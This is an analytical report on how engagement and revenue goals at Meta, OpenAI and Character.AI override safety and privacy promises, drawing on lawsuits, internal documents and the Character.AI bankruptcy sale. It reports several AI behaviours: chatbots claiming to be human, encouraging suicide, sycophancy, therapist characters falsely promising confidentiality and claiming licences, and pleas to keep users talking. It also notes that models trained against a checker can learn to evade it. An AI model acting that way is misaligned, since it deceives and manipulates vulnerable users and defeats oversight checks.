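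According to a February 2025 document, Meta's team for vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year. Reuters calculated this limit at about $135 million. The clearest scam adverts brought in about $3.5 billion in six months, so even if the team never made a mistake, it could have removed less than 4% of that revenue before reaching the limit. The manager in charge urged caution and wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

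Like the launch rule in Stepanov's note about Facebook's ranking, the reported guardrail protected the company's results instead of its users:

- usual guardrail: maximise revenue, subject to fraud ≤ a set limit
- reported guardrail: minimise fraud, subject to revenue lost ≤ 0.15% of the total

To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose Meta's software sorts suspicious advertisers into three groups by how likely they are to be fraudulent.

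| Chance of fraud | Revenue from the group | Expected revenue from fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | $100 million | $97 million |
| 80% | $200 million | $160 million |
| 50% | $400 million | $200 million |

If the team can give up $135 million, it should block all of the first group and $35 million of the second. This removes about $125 million of fraud and leaves $332 million. If the company instead capped the remaining fraud at $100 million, the team would have to block the first two groups and half of the third, which would cost $500 million.

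If fraud and revenue double in every group, the revenue limit lets the team remove only $131 million of the $914 million in fraud, leaving $783 million. The cap on fraud would still be $100 million, and the company would have to give up whatever revenue was needed to meet it. A limit on lost revenue fixes how much the company will give up for safety and leaves users with the remaining risk.

Some limit was reasonable, because $143 million of that $500 million would have come from honest businesses, which could fairly complain if software mistook them for frauds and blocked their adverts. But Meta could have limited the number of honest advertisers it blocked. The limit in the document counted revenue from both scams and honest adverts, so the team used up its allowance even when it correctly blocked scams.

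Stone replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The manager's reference to guardrails suggests that the 0.15% was a limit, but one email is weak evidence.

Meta also banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. An advertiser it considered 90% likely to be a fraud could stay, but had to pay more to win an advertising auction. This resembles the penalty on a breach in the theory section, except that Meta received the money. The charge was not simply a fee for permission to defraud people, since Stone said that in tests scam reports fell and revenue fell slightly.

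The cache also shows that in the second half of 2024, a team devoted to Chinese advertisers cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from banned adverts from 19% to 9%. Meta then asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", according to one document. By the middle of 2025 the share was back to about 16%. Reuters could not find out what Zuckerberg had said. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. In an exchange from May 2025, one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies whose accounts were behind most of a surge in banned adverts, and a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

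Fines had little effect on this calculation unless they were very large. Staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but wrote in November 2024 that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk. In Taiwan, where regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam advert from an unverified advertiser, staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit there. Meta rushed to check its advertisers' identities. Its systems then showed many of the blocked adverts in other countries, which recovered much of the revenue and moved the harm to those countries. Stone denied that Meta acts only when regulators force it to.

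Many of the scam adverts that got through were not overrides, because a rule against scams isn't a promise to catch every one. The case for an override is much stronger where staff had already identified the advertisers and chose to keep them because of what they paid. For those advertisers, the Pulitzer Prizes' collection has evidence for all four parts of the test: a public rule, adverts that broke it, the income from them, and an employee giving that income as the reason for keeping them.

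### Chatbots for teenagers

Reuters also obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots and reported on them in August 2025. The document is more than 200 pages long and sets out what the chatbots may say, for use by staff and contractors. It allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone called them erroneous and said company policies prohibit sexual role play between adults and minors. Senator Markey's office noted in a letter that Meta purportedly bans children from its platforms.

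Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the 200 pages of rules. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said Zuckerberg had complained in 2024 that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this, and nothing in the published rules gives engagement as the reason for them.

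The rules also did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be human. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive difficulties after a stroke, exchanged romantic messages with a Meta chatbot that repeatedly assured him it was real and gave him an address. He fell while hurrying to meet it in March 2025 and died three days later. Meta declined to discuss his death. The case shows that a false assurance during a conversation can matter greatly, even if a disclaimer at the start warned the user about accuracy.

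In January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed internal Meta messages as part of a lawsuit. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) carries a Reuters account of them. In one message, from March 2024, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge had refused, "stating Mark decision". Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, had already objected to a plan to let adults create romantic characters who were under 18.

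This is evidence of what employees believed Zuckerberg had decided, but none of the documents cited in the filing is a message he wrote. Stone pointed out that some of them favour Meta, because they record Zuckerberg saying that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger teenagers and that adults should not have romantic characters under 18. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, he wanted looser rules because he favoured choice and opposed censorship. Those may not have been his real reasons, but the messages in the DZRH News report do not establish that he rejected parental controls to keep teenagers talking to the chatbots. Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026 while it worked on a new version.

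### What two juries decided

Juries ruled against Meta on different questions in two trials in March 2026. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a young woman told a Los Angeles court that Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health when she was a child. The jury found that Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, had been negligent in designing their apps and had harmed her as a result. It awarded her $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment, with Meta to pay 70%. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and both companies appealed in July.

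The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* takes the verdict as proof that a court can treat psychological harm from addictive design as a personal injury. That is significant if it survives the appeal. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects that a feed's design is mostly a way of presenting other people's posts, and that a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for those posts. Neither view has much to do with promises. Negligent design and broken promises can each occur without the other. The verdict is therefore evidence about harm and fault, but it doesn't bear on the first two parts of the test.

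The New Mexico verdict is more relevant because the state sued under a consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act. It accused Meta of making false or misleading statements about safety and of designing its apps in ways that enabled child exploitation and addicted young users. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $375 million, which works out to $5,000 per violation. The total does not show which statements the jury thought misleading, or whether Meta made them to increase engagement.

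A case brought by 29 states might have covered this more thoroughly. It concerned what Meta's executives had told the public about addiction, and the judge reviewed the evidence in *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, June 2026). The table puts three of the executives' statements next to internal material she cited.

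| What Meta told the public | What employees wrote |
|---|---|
| In 2018, that wanting something to be addictive played no part in its design process | That rewarding more sessions gave the company an incentive to make the product more addictive |
| In 2021, that keeping more eyeballs on its services for longer was "not actually how we build our products" | That the product exploited weaknesses in human psychology to increase engagement and time spent |
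| Also in 2021, that Mosseri did not believe research suggested its products were addictive | That addiction was common on Instagram |

Zuckerberg also agreed under questioning that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. Meta argued that social media addiction is not an accepted diagnosis, so nobody could knowingly lie about it. It also argued that many of the statements were opinions or "puffery", the legal term for praise too vague to count as a claim. The judge thought a jury could reasonably take the denials to mean that Meta did not design its apps to cause compulsive use, and she left it to a jury to decide whether that was false.

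The order also shows how difficult the first part of the test can be. The states had evidence of more than a hundred statements they considered deceptive, but neither side had given the judge a list of the ones the claims depended on. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled the case in August 2026 while denying the allegations, so no jury ruled on the statements.

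### Claims against OpenAI and Character.AI

Nine states have since made similar arguments against OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages. They are therefore not independent investigations that reached the same result. The nine state courts may still answer the same questions differently.

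The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They point to the company's age classifications for its app and to an unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. The pledge may well satisfy the first part of the test, since an investigator can measure a share of computing power. The states also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent.

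OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update supports the claim that the update made the model sycophantic, but not the claim that the company intended to make anyone dependent. Courts have not yet tested the allegations in the complaints. If the cases reach discovery, they could produce records showing how much OpenAI's managers cared about return visits when they launched the update.

Private plaintiffs filed five more suits in the same week. One concerns children's data. The advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners brought the other four for people who say OpenAI's products harmed them. Bernard and Hendrix count a dozen earlier complaints from the same group, and the California courts are handling many of these together. Some suits against OpenAI concern deaths. Court filings allege that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide of Adam Raine, who died at 16 in April 2025, and offered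 to help him prepare for it. Another case concerns Austin Gordon, who died at 40 after what The Nation describes as a delusional spiral with the chatbot.

Causation will often be the hardest question in such a case. A transcript can show what the chatbot wrote, but a person may have been in despair for many reasons, and the court has to decide what would have happened if the replies had been different. Plaintiffs who blame the pursuit of engagement would also need to connect the replies to a training reward or a launch decision.

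In two of the earliest cases, the families of Sewell Setzer, 14, and Juliana Peralta, 13, sued Character.AI after the children became deeply involved with its chatbots and took their own lives. The company and its partner Google settled both suits on undisclosed terms without admitting liability. Because of the settlements, no jury will examine how Character.AI trained the characters those children were talking to, or what the company knew about them at the time.

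## Privacy promises when conversations become valuable data

The lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbots have mostly concerned what the characters wrote to users, but users' messages are also valuable. After the company went bankrupt in October 2026, it offered millions of these private conversations for sale. Most companies can profit from chats without selling them, by using them to train a model or to predict what a user will click on or buy.

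These uses can form a loop. Personal details improve the predictions, better predictions raise engagement and advertising revenue, and people who talk to a chatbot more also tell it more about themselves. For example, suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for recipes, half of them cooking for a party and half living alone. An advert for a party kit would get clicks from 4% of the first group and none of the second, an advert for a single-portion kit would get clicks from 4% of the second group and none of the first, and each advertiser pays $3 a click. If the company knows only that these people want recipes, showing either advert to everyone brings in 20 clicks and $60. If earlier chats reveal who lives alone, the company can show each person the right advert and earn $120. Users also see more relevant adverts, so this isn't necessarily bad for them.

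In March 2023, Sarah Wang, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, predicted that companies with a "magical data feedback loop" from user engagement to their models would be among the biggest winners. Her firm had just invested in Character.AI, according to Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*, which quotes her post. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general alleged that Character.AI "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions", according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, a report for two American consumer groups, found that Character.AI also regularly emailed people to draw them back into conversation with a character they had used.

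The loop does not guarantee a profit. By 2025 Character.AI had largely stopped building its own models and relied more on open models such as Meta's Llama. Its active users spent about two hours a day with the chatbots, but the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy.

### Phone numbers given for security

The clearest precedents come from social media. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, accused Facebook in 2019 and Twitter in 2022 of asking people for phone numbers to protect their accounts and then using them to target ads.

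An advertiser uploads a list of its customers' phone numbers or email addresses, the platform finds users with the same details, and the advertiser pays to reach them. The matches included users who had never put their phone number on their profile but had supplied it so that the platform could text them a login code.

According to the FTC, more than 140 million people gave Twitter a phone number or email address for security purposes from 2013 to 2019, and Twitter also used that information to target ads. Twitter paid $150 million, or roughly a dollar per person. Facebook paid $5 billion, but its settlement also covered many other complaints, including how it shared data with outside apps, so it is hard to tell how much of that was for its use of phone numbers.

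Neither company went to trial, but both had already publicly acknowledged the practice, so the conduct was hardly in dispute. The first two parts of the four-part test are about as firm as they could be, because the companies gave a specific reason for collecting the numbers and then used them for something else. The third is likely, since each extra match gave the company another person to sell to advertisers, but the FTC did not publish an estimate of the extra revenue.

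Twitter and Facebook gave different explanations for using security details in advertising. Twitter said in 2019 that it had done so inadvertently. In Facebook's case, academic researchers added a phone number to an account for security and found that advertisers could target it within weeks. A Facebook spokesperson then said that the company used information people provided to personalise their experience, including adverts. That is close to an admission that Facebook used the numbers on purpose, which makes its case the stronger example of an override.

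### Changing a policy and breaking one

Chatbot developers mostly reserve the right to use what people type. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King and colleagues (2025) at Stanford compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. According to a Stanford summary quoted by Hengesbach and Winters, only some of the six let consumers opt out. King and colleagues did not trace data, so their study shows what the companies allow themselves to do with chats, which may be more than they actually do.

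Anthropic had been an exception until the autumn of 2025, when it asked its consumer users whether it could train on their chats. The switch on the consent screen was on by default. If users left it on, Anthropic could keep their data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The new terms applied only to chats that people started or resumed after the change.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people tell its chatbots to target adverts at them. It announced the change about ten weeks ahead, and users could opt out only by not using the chatbots. Hengesbach and Winters ask readers to imagine adverts based on conversations about suicidal thoughts or psychiatric medication. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics and several other subjects to select adverts, which should rule out their example if its software recognises the subject. It is unclear whether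 a question about how to sleep after a divorce would count as a conversation about health.

None of these companies broke a promise merely by announcing a new policy. A person who chose Anthropic because it didn't train on her chats has reason to feel let down, but she received notice and could refuse. Applying new terms to conversations people had under the old ones would be different. The FTC warned in 2024 that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrites its terms to use existing data for AI.

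The distinction between breaching a promise and changing it with notice protects companies more than users. A company can change its policy for the same reason that would make a breach an override, and the change still passes the test because the company gave notice. Notice also protects users less than it seems to when the company picks the default, as Meta's figures on hidden like counts showed.

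Consent can fail even when users have to opt in. OpenAI briefly let people make shared ChatGPT conversations visible to search engines. Hengesbach and Winters describe how it withdrew the feature after concerns that people had not understood the warning. OpenAI said it did so because the feature created too many opportunities to share things by accident. This looks like a design error that the company corrected, since it had little engagement to gain from keeping the feature.

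### Adverts in ChatGPT

OpenAI published its advertising principles in January 2026, before it had shown any adverts. It promised that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data, and that users could turn personalisation off. It also said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

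OpenAI began its first test of adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, limiting it to logged-in adults on the free tier and the cheapest subscription, Go (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Free users can avoid adverts by accepting fewer messages a day. OpenAI does not show adverts to anyone it believes to be under 18, or near conversations on sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It has since extended the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand and then, by August, to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

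OpenAI's description of how it picks an advert has changed as the programme has grown.

| When | What OpenAI uses to match adverts to a user | How it chooses between advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | The current conversation | Not described |
| February 2026 | The topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with adverts, with memory also listed in an illustration | The most relevant advert comes first |
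| Autumn 2026 | The current conversation, the advert and its web page, hints from the advertiser and, with personalisation on, signals from the user's "broader ChatGPT experience" | An auction that weighs bids by relevance |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers. The January statement was not a promise to ignore past chats, because the same principles mentioned personalisation and how to switch it off. But someone who read only the sentence about current conversations would have been surprised in February. The newest wording is the vaguest, and a user cannot tell from it which parts of her "broader ChatGPT experience" count.

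The restriction on sensitive subjects has a similar gap. It governs where an advert can appear, but the launch terms do not state whether a conversation about depression can affect the adverts beside a later conversation about holidays.

OpenAI calls its method a relevance-weighted, second-price auction but has not published the formula. A common version multiplies each advertiser's maximum bid by the predicted chance of a click. The advertiser with the highest score wins and pays only enough to match the runner-up's score. OpenAI recommends starting bids of $3 to $5 a click, so suppose two companies bid to place an ad under a recipe.

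| Advert | Maximum bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal kit | $3 | 2% | 6 cents |
| Grocery delivery | $5 | 1% | 5 cents |

The meal kit wins and pays $2.50 a click, since $2.50 × 2% is 5 cents. Had the grocery company bid more than $6, it would have won with an advert half as likely to interest the user. So the February statement that the most relevant advert comes first no longer describes the whole process, though OpenAI presented it as a feature of the test, not a lasting commitment.

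Now suppose the user's past chats reveal that she has no car, and the predicted chance that she clicks on the grocery delivery advert rises to 3%. The advert's score rises to 15 cents, so it wins, and the advertiser pays $2 a click. The meal kit is now the runner-up, with a score of 6 cents. OpenAI's expected income from showing an advert equals that score, so her past chats have raised it from 5 cents to 6, even though no advertiser ever reads them.

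OpenAI promises that conversations stay private and explains that advertisers have no access to chats, memories or personal details. The promise does not rule out OpenAI analysing conversations for advertising itself, which it openly says it does. A user who takes "private" to mean that nobody will use her chats to sell her things misreads the promise, though not unreasonably.

Advertisers receive totals, such as how many people saw an advert and how many clicked. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced tools that measure what people do after clicking, such as buying something or signing up. One is a pixel, a small piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports the visitor's actions. OpenAI says that advertisers still get only aggregated results and that the stronger signals help it show more relevant adverts. The promise restricts what OpenAI sends to advertisers,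 but these tools send information from advertisers to OpenAI. OpenAI can use that information to check whether its prediction was right, which it cannot do from a chat alone.

An advertiser could nevertheless learn something about an individual from a click. It can give OpenAI hints about which conversations suit a group of adverts and add its own tag to the web address that a click opens. For example, a recruitment agency could use a separate tag for adverts aimed at conversations about leaving a job. When someone arrived with that tag, the agency could guess what she had been discussing, and if she filled in a form, it could connect the guess with her name. The guess might be wrong, because hints do not guarantee which conversations an advert appears in. Search advertising permits the same inference, and OpenAI has said it will guard against very narrow targeting. But users confide more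 in a chatbot than in a search box, so a correct guess could reveal more.

### Whether adverts change the answers

OpenAI's most definite promise is that adverts do not influence answers. The company labels adverts as sponsored and places them below the reply. Outsiders could test for crude influence by asking the same questions from accounts with and without adverts, though they would need to ensure both accounts used the same model.

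Keeping adverts separate from answers is worthwhile because people are bad at noticing when the two are mixed. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no adverts, with labelled adverts in its answers, or with unlabelled ones. Participants struggled to spot the adverts and rated the answers with unlabelled adverts more highly. Once they learned about the adverts, they found them manipulative. A company that mixed adverts into its answers and tracked only the ratings would therefore have an incentive to hide them better. The researchers had instructed their chatbot to include adverts in its answers, so the experiment is not evidence that ChatGPT does this.

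Advertising could also influence ChatGPT's answers less directly, through how OpenAI chooses which model to launch. Suppose two versions give equally accurate advice, but one ends more of its answers with a suggestion to buy something, and more people then click on the advert below. If the A/B test measures advertising revenue, that version has an advantage, even though no advertiser has changed an answer. OpenAI has not said that it uses revenue in this way. To rule it out, the company would need to keep advertising results away from the people who train and approve the model.

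The January statement about time spent raises a related doubt. The "Long-term value" section of the February terms, which has the same heading as the January one, discusses the relevance of adverts and doesn't mention time. OpenAI referred readers back to the January principles, so the omission doesn't withdraw the statement, but advertising has changed the business around it. Before advertising, another reply to a free user used computing power and earned OpenAI nothing directly. If an advert appears under one reply in five and earns 5 cents, each further reply earns a cent on average. A fifth more replies would then bring in about a fifth more revenue from that user, whether or not anybody at the company optimises for time. Charging by the click weakens the link between replies and revenue a little, because a user who clicks has left the conversation.

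Zoë Hitzig, an economist who resigned from OpenAI as the test began, made this argument in the *New York Times*. She expected the first adverts to follow the principles but worried about later versions, because advertising would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. She compared OpenAI to Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then let both promises lapse. She wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive.

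OpenAI's updates have repeated that answers stay independent and conversations stay private. In March it also reported that adverts had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that dismissal rates were low. OpenAI would be using trust as a guardrail metric if it would stop the programme when trust fell, but it gave no figures and no threshold for stopping. The result covered less than seven weeks, and it is weak evidence about privacy because users who cannot see how their past chats affect the adverts cannot react to that use. None of this answers Hitzig's prediction about what OpenAI will do once it depends on advertising revenue. Nothing OpenAI has published so far shows that it has broken its principles, and her argument does not require that it has.

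Chats can also leave a company through trackers, a route that no advertising policy describes. Trackers are pieces of code from companies such as Google and Meta that report what visitors do, and many websites contain them. If a chatbot's web page includes one, it may send the page's address or title, either of which can reveal the subject of a conversation. Plaintiffs have sued OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, alleging that they shared users' chats in this way. The Perplexity plaintiffs voluntarily dropped their case, so it did not settle whether the allegation was true. These claims are easier to check than most, because a technician can record what a browser sends and compare it with the privacy policy. The recording would not show why the tracker was there, and a marketing team may have installed it without thinking about chats.

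### Characters that promise confidentiality

Companion chatbots make privacy promises that their makers did not write. Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (June 2025) asked the FTC and state authorities to investigate Character.AI and Meta. Its testers had asked a Character.AI therapist character with more than 46 million interactions whether they could share private information in confidence. The character replied that anything they shared was confidential unless a court required disclosure, but Character.AI's privacy policy allowed the company to use chats for purposes including product development and marketing.

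Hengesbach and Winters repeated the test on five of the most popular therapist and psychiatrist characters, asking each, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?" All five promised not to share it without the user's consent, although the psychiatrist character made an exception for a risk of harm. One told the tester that anything she shared "stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The company's terms gave it the right to distribute and commercialise what users submitted.

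The language model probably generated these promises without any instruction from the company. Users create the characters by supplying a name, a short description and a greeting, and the model writes everything after that. Testers from the Consumer Federation of America created a trauma therapist and specified that it had no licence, but it told a user that it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a licence number. Accounts of therapy in the model's training data describe therapists as licensed and bound to confidentiality, so the model can produce both claims unprompted.

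Character.AI's best defence is the notice at the bottom of the screen, which warns that everything said is fiction. That is a fair answer to a complaint that a character lied as part of a story. It is much less convincing when a user asks what will happen to her own words, because she is then asking about the product. The company had also been publicly warned in June 2025 that its characters were making privacy promises, and the later test suggests that it had not stopped them.

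This case is incomplete evidence that engagement objectives overrode privacy promises. A promise of confidentiality plausibly leads people to confide more and talk for longer, but none of the tests compared users who received the promise with users who didn't. There is also no evidence that Character.AI left the promises in place because they raised engagement. Even calling this a breach requires caution, because a company may have the right to share a conversation and never use it. With the bankruptcy, whether a company would use that right became a practical question.

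### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and AI talent. Disney had agreed to license the company's technology for $20 million and to hire most of its staff. At the first hearing, the company's lawyer said Disney was not interested in the kind of data that worried the states, and that nobody had yet made an offer for the user data or the chatbot business.

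Within five weeks, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had offered $10 million. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the company was formed one day before Character.AI chose its bid as the starting point for an auction. Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026) lists what the contract would transfer, including account details, the contents of chats, advertising and usage data, training datasets and the AI models. According to IBTimes UK, the contract also covered risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged.

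Smirks and Pangs won the auction. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the venture fund Octave backs the buyer and that the bid totals $32 million including other benefits. Character.AI had more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. If the buyer received only the other 19 million accounts, it would be paying about $1.70 for each. The bid also covers the brand, the app, the models and accounts in other countries, so the price of one person's chat history is lower than that.

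When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it told users that their information "continues to be protected under our Privacy Policy" (Townhall, *Data Privacy Nightmare*, 2026). Lawyers disagreed about how much protection this gave. Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) compares a passage that let the company disclose "certain information" in a sale of its assets with a separate notice that told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, objected that the company had not warned users that it might sell intimate conversations. Lawyers also cited the characters' own promises of confidentiality.

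Character.AI responded that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer", according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The company says Smirks and Pangs is buying the platform to run it, and that chats are included so people can keep their characters and histories. This defense is partly reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for years, and a notice about selling data most naturally suggests data brokers. But the buyer is paying cash for a package that, under the contract, expressly includes the chats. "Certain information" was also a poor way to tell people that the package could include everything they had told a therapist character.

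Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed Character.AI's sale of user data. They argued mainly that the contract did not oblige the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and that the buyer could resell the chats. According to Exame, Character.AI declares in the contract that its policies and users' consents allow the buyer to continue processing the data for the same purposes as before, and the contract excludes any data the company was legally required to delete before the sale. However, the declaration does not commit the buyer to using the data only for those purposes, so the states' objection still stands.

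Some protections have changed since the auction. The buyer will not receive accounts registered to users under 18 or any of the associated data. This addresses the most emotive objection, but it relies on the age people gave when they signed up, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 is treated as an adult. It also may not cover the models, because deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model has already learned from them. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale of both data and models until it knows how the company built them, because they may derive from data it had no right to collect.

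The judge, Brendan Shannon, approved an independent privacy ombudsman on 17 November to review the sale. *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that he preferred the company's proposal to a broader one from the states. He set the hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. When Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reported on the case on 4 December, he had not yet ruled, and the company expected to complete the transfer around the end of the month. The states had asked that any order at least exclude the most sensitive categories of data and attach conditions to the rest.

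If the sale breaks a privacy promise, the cause will be insolvency rather than an engagement objective. A bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors, and it would be tempted to sell its users' conversations even if they talked for only two minutes a day. Engagement explains why Character.AI had so much to sell. It may matter again after the sale, since the purchase price equals only about four months of the company's losses before it filed. Disney hired the staff, which will have cut costs, but the new owner will still need to earn more from the users than Character.AI did, and it will have their conversations to work with.

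## Design responses and how well they work

Whoever runs Character.AI next will need to earn more from its users, and a sincere promise to look after them won't by itself change how its characters reply. A company that means to keep such a promise can build it into what the product optimizes for, how it is trained, the decision to launch it, how it handles data or how it charges. Few companies have published trials of these safeguards, so much of the evidence comes from cases in which one was missing.

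### In the objective

A company can either penalize a breach of a promise in the product's objective or forbid it. A penalty suits a promise about degree, such as keeping notifications to a reasonable number. A promise never to do something needs a limit, because enough engagement can outweigh any penalty. In the simplest limit for a chatbot, the model drafts several replies while the user waits, a second model checks each one against the promise, and the software discards those that fail. If none passes, the chatbot just says goodnight.

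This limit works only as well as the checker detects pleas, and a model trained against a checker can learn to make the kinds of plea it misses. Developers can reduce this problem by training with one checker and testing with either a different checker or human readers.

Developers can also base the reward on users' considered judgement. Platforms already survey people about individual posts, and a chatbot company could ask a user the next morning, when she knows how tired she is, whether she was glad the conversation had gone on. But people choose whether to answer, which can skew the results. Suppose 100 users stay after a chatbot's plea to keep talking, and 40 are glad they stayed while 60 regret it. If half of the first group and a quarter of the second answer, the company receives 20 favourable answers and 15 unfavourable ones. The plea then has a 57% approval rate, even though most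 users regretted staying. To check for this, the company could pay a small random sample enough that nearly everyone in it answers.

A stricter approach would let the system personalise only according to preferences people state. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, describes the group's model law. By default, a platform could shape a feed using only data that reflects a user's express preferences, though adults could opt in to the use of more data. Similarly, a chatbot would follow a user's instruction to stop talking at eleven. This avoids inferring users' wishes from their behaviour, but most people never change their settings, so the product would have to behave well without their instructions.

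### In training and written principles

Leaving message counts, return visits and thumbs-up clicks out of the reward removes the most direct way for engagement to shape a chatbot's behaviour, but engagement can still shape it through the choice of which version to launch. Suppose a team trains ten versions without any such data. On average, they plead with users to stay in 10% of farewells, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points due to chance. The team launches the version that draws the most messages. If pleading accounts for the differences in messages, that version will plead in about 16% of farewells, because the highest of ten random draws is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If the rates in each later set of ten vary by the same amount around the previous winner's rate, the rate reaches about 28% by the third launch, even though no version was trained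 on engagement data.

Excluding feedback from training also discards useful information, because a thumbs-down often points to a real fault. A developer could use the clicks only to select conversations for review, and then train on the reviewers' assessments.

Those reviewers can use written principles to decide what to look for. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models not to flatter users and to respect users' relationships with other people. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to optimise for engagement or reliance, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for working code without wanting to learn how to write it. It also tells Claude not to manipulate users against their interests, even if a business that has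 built a product on Claude instructs it to.

The plea conflicts with both documents. The question about what is on her mind is harder to judge. The constitution's test is whether the user would endorse the habit on reflection. That seems like the right test, but two careful testers could disagree about the answer. A rule such as "do not ask a question after a farewell" would be much easier to check, but it would forbid some conversations that people enjoy.

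Principles also need somebody to enforce them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company launched its April 2025 update, but the company had no pre-launch test for it.

### In the launch decision

A guardrail metric is more likely to hold if its owner can block a release and has no engagement target. A veto over releases would not have helped the teams at Meta that wanted private accounts for teenagers in 2020, because the problem was in a product that had already launched. An owner in that position would need the power to hold back other releases until the company fixed the problem.

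Short tests miss slow harms, so some companies keep a random group of users on the old version for months and compare them with everyone else. On a service with 50 million users, a 1% comparison group would have 500,000 people. That would be enough to reliably detect a rise in a serious harm from 10 to about 14 cases per 100,000 users, provided that software could count the cases. Facebook and YouTube learned from comparisons over months or years that some early effects on engagement had reversed. But managers will miss any harm if they look only at the engagement figures. And if the company believes the new version is safer, it is leaving half a million people on the worse one, so it should end the comparison once the result is clear.

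Expert testers can notice faults that no metric covers, but a company will give their doubts little weight when an A/B result is good unless it decides beforehand how much those doubts count. Suppose ten testers talk to each new version, and the company stops the launch if at least three report the same fault. If each tester has a 40% chance of noticing a real fault and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there, this rule would stop about 83% of faulty versions and 1% of sound ones. These figures assume that the testers judge independently, which they won't if they discuss the model first.

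### In the data

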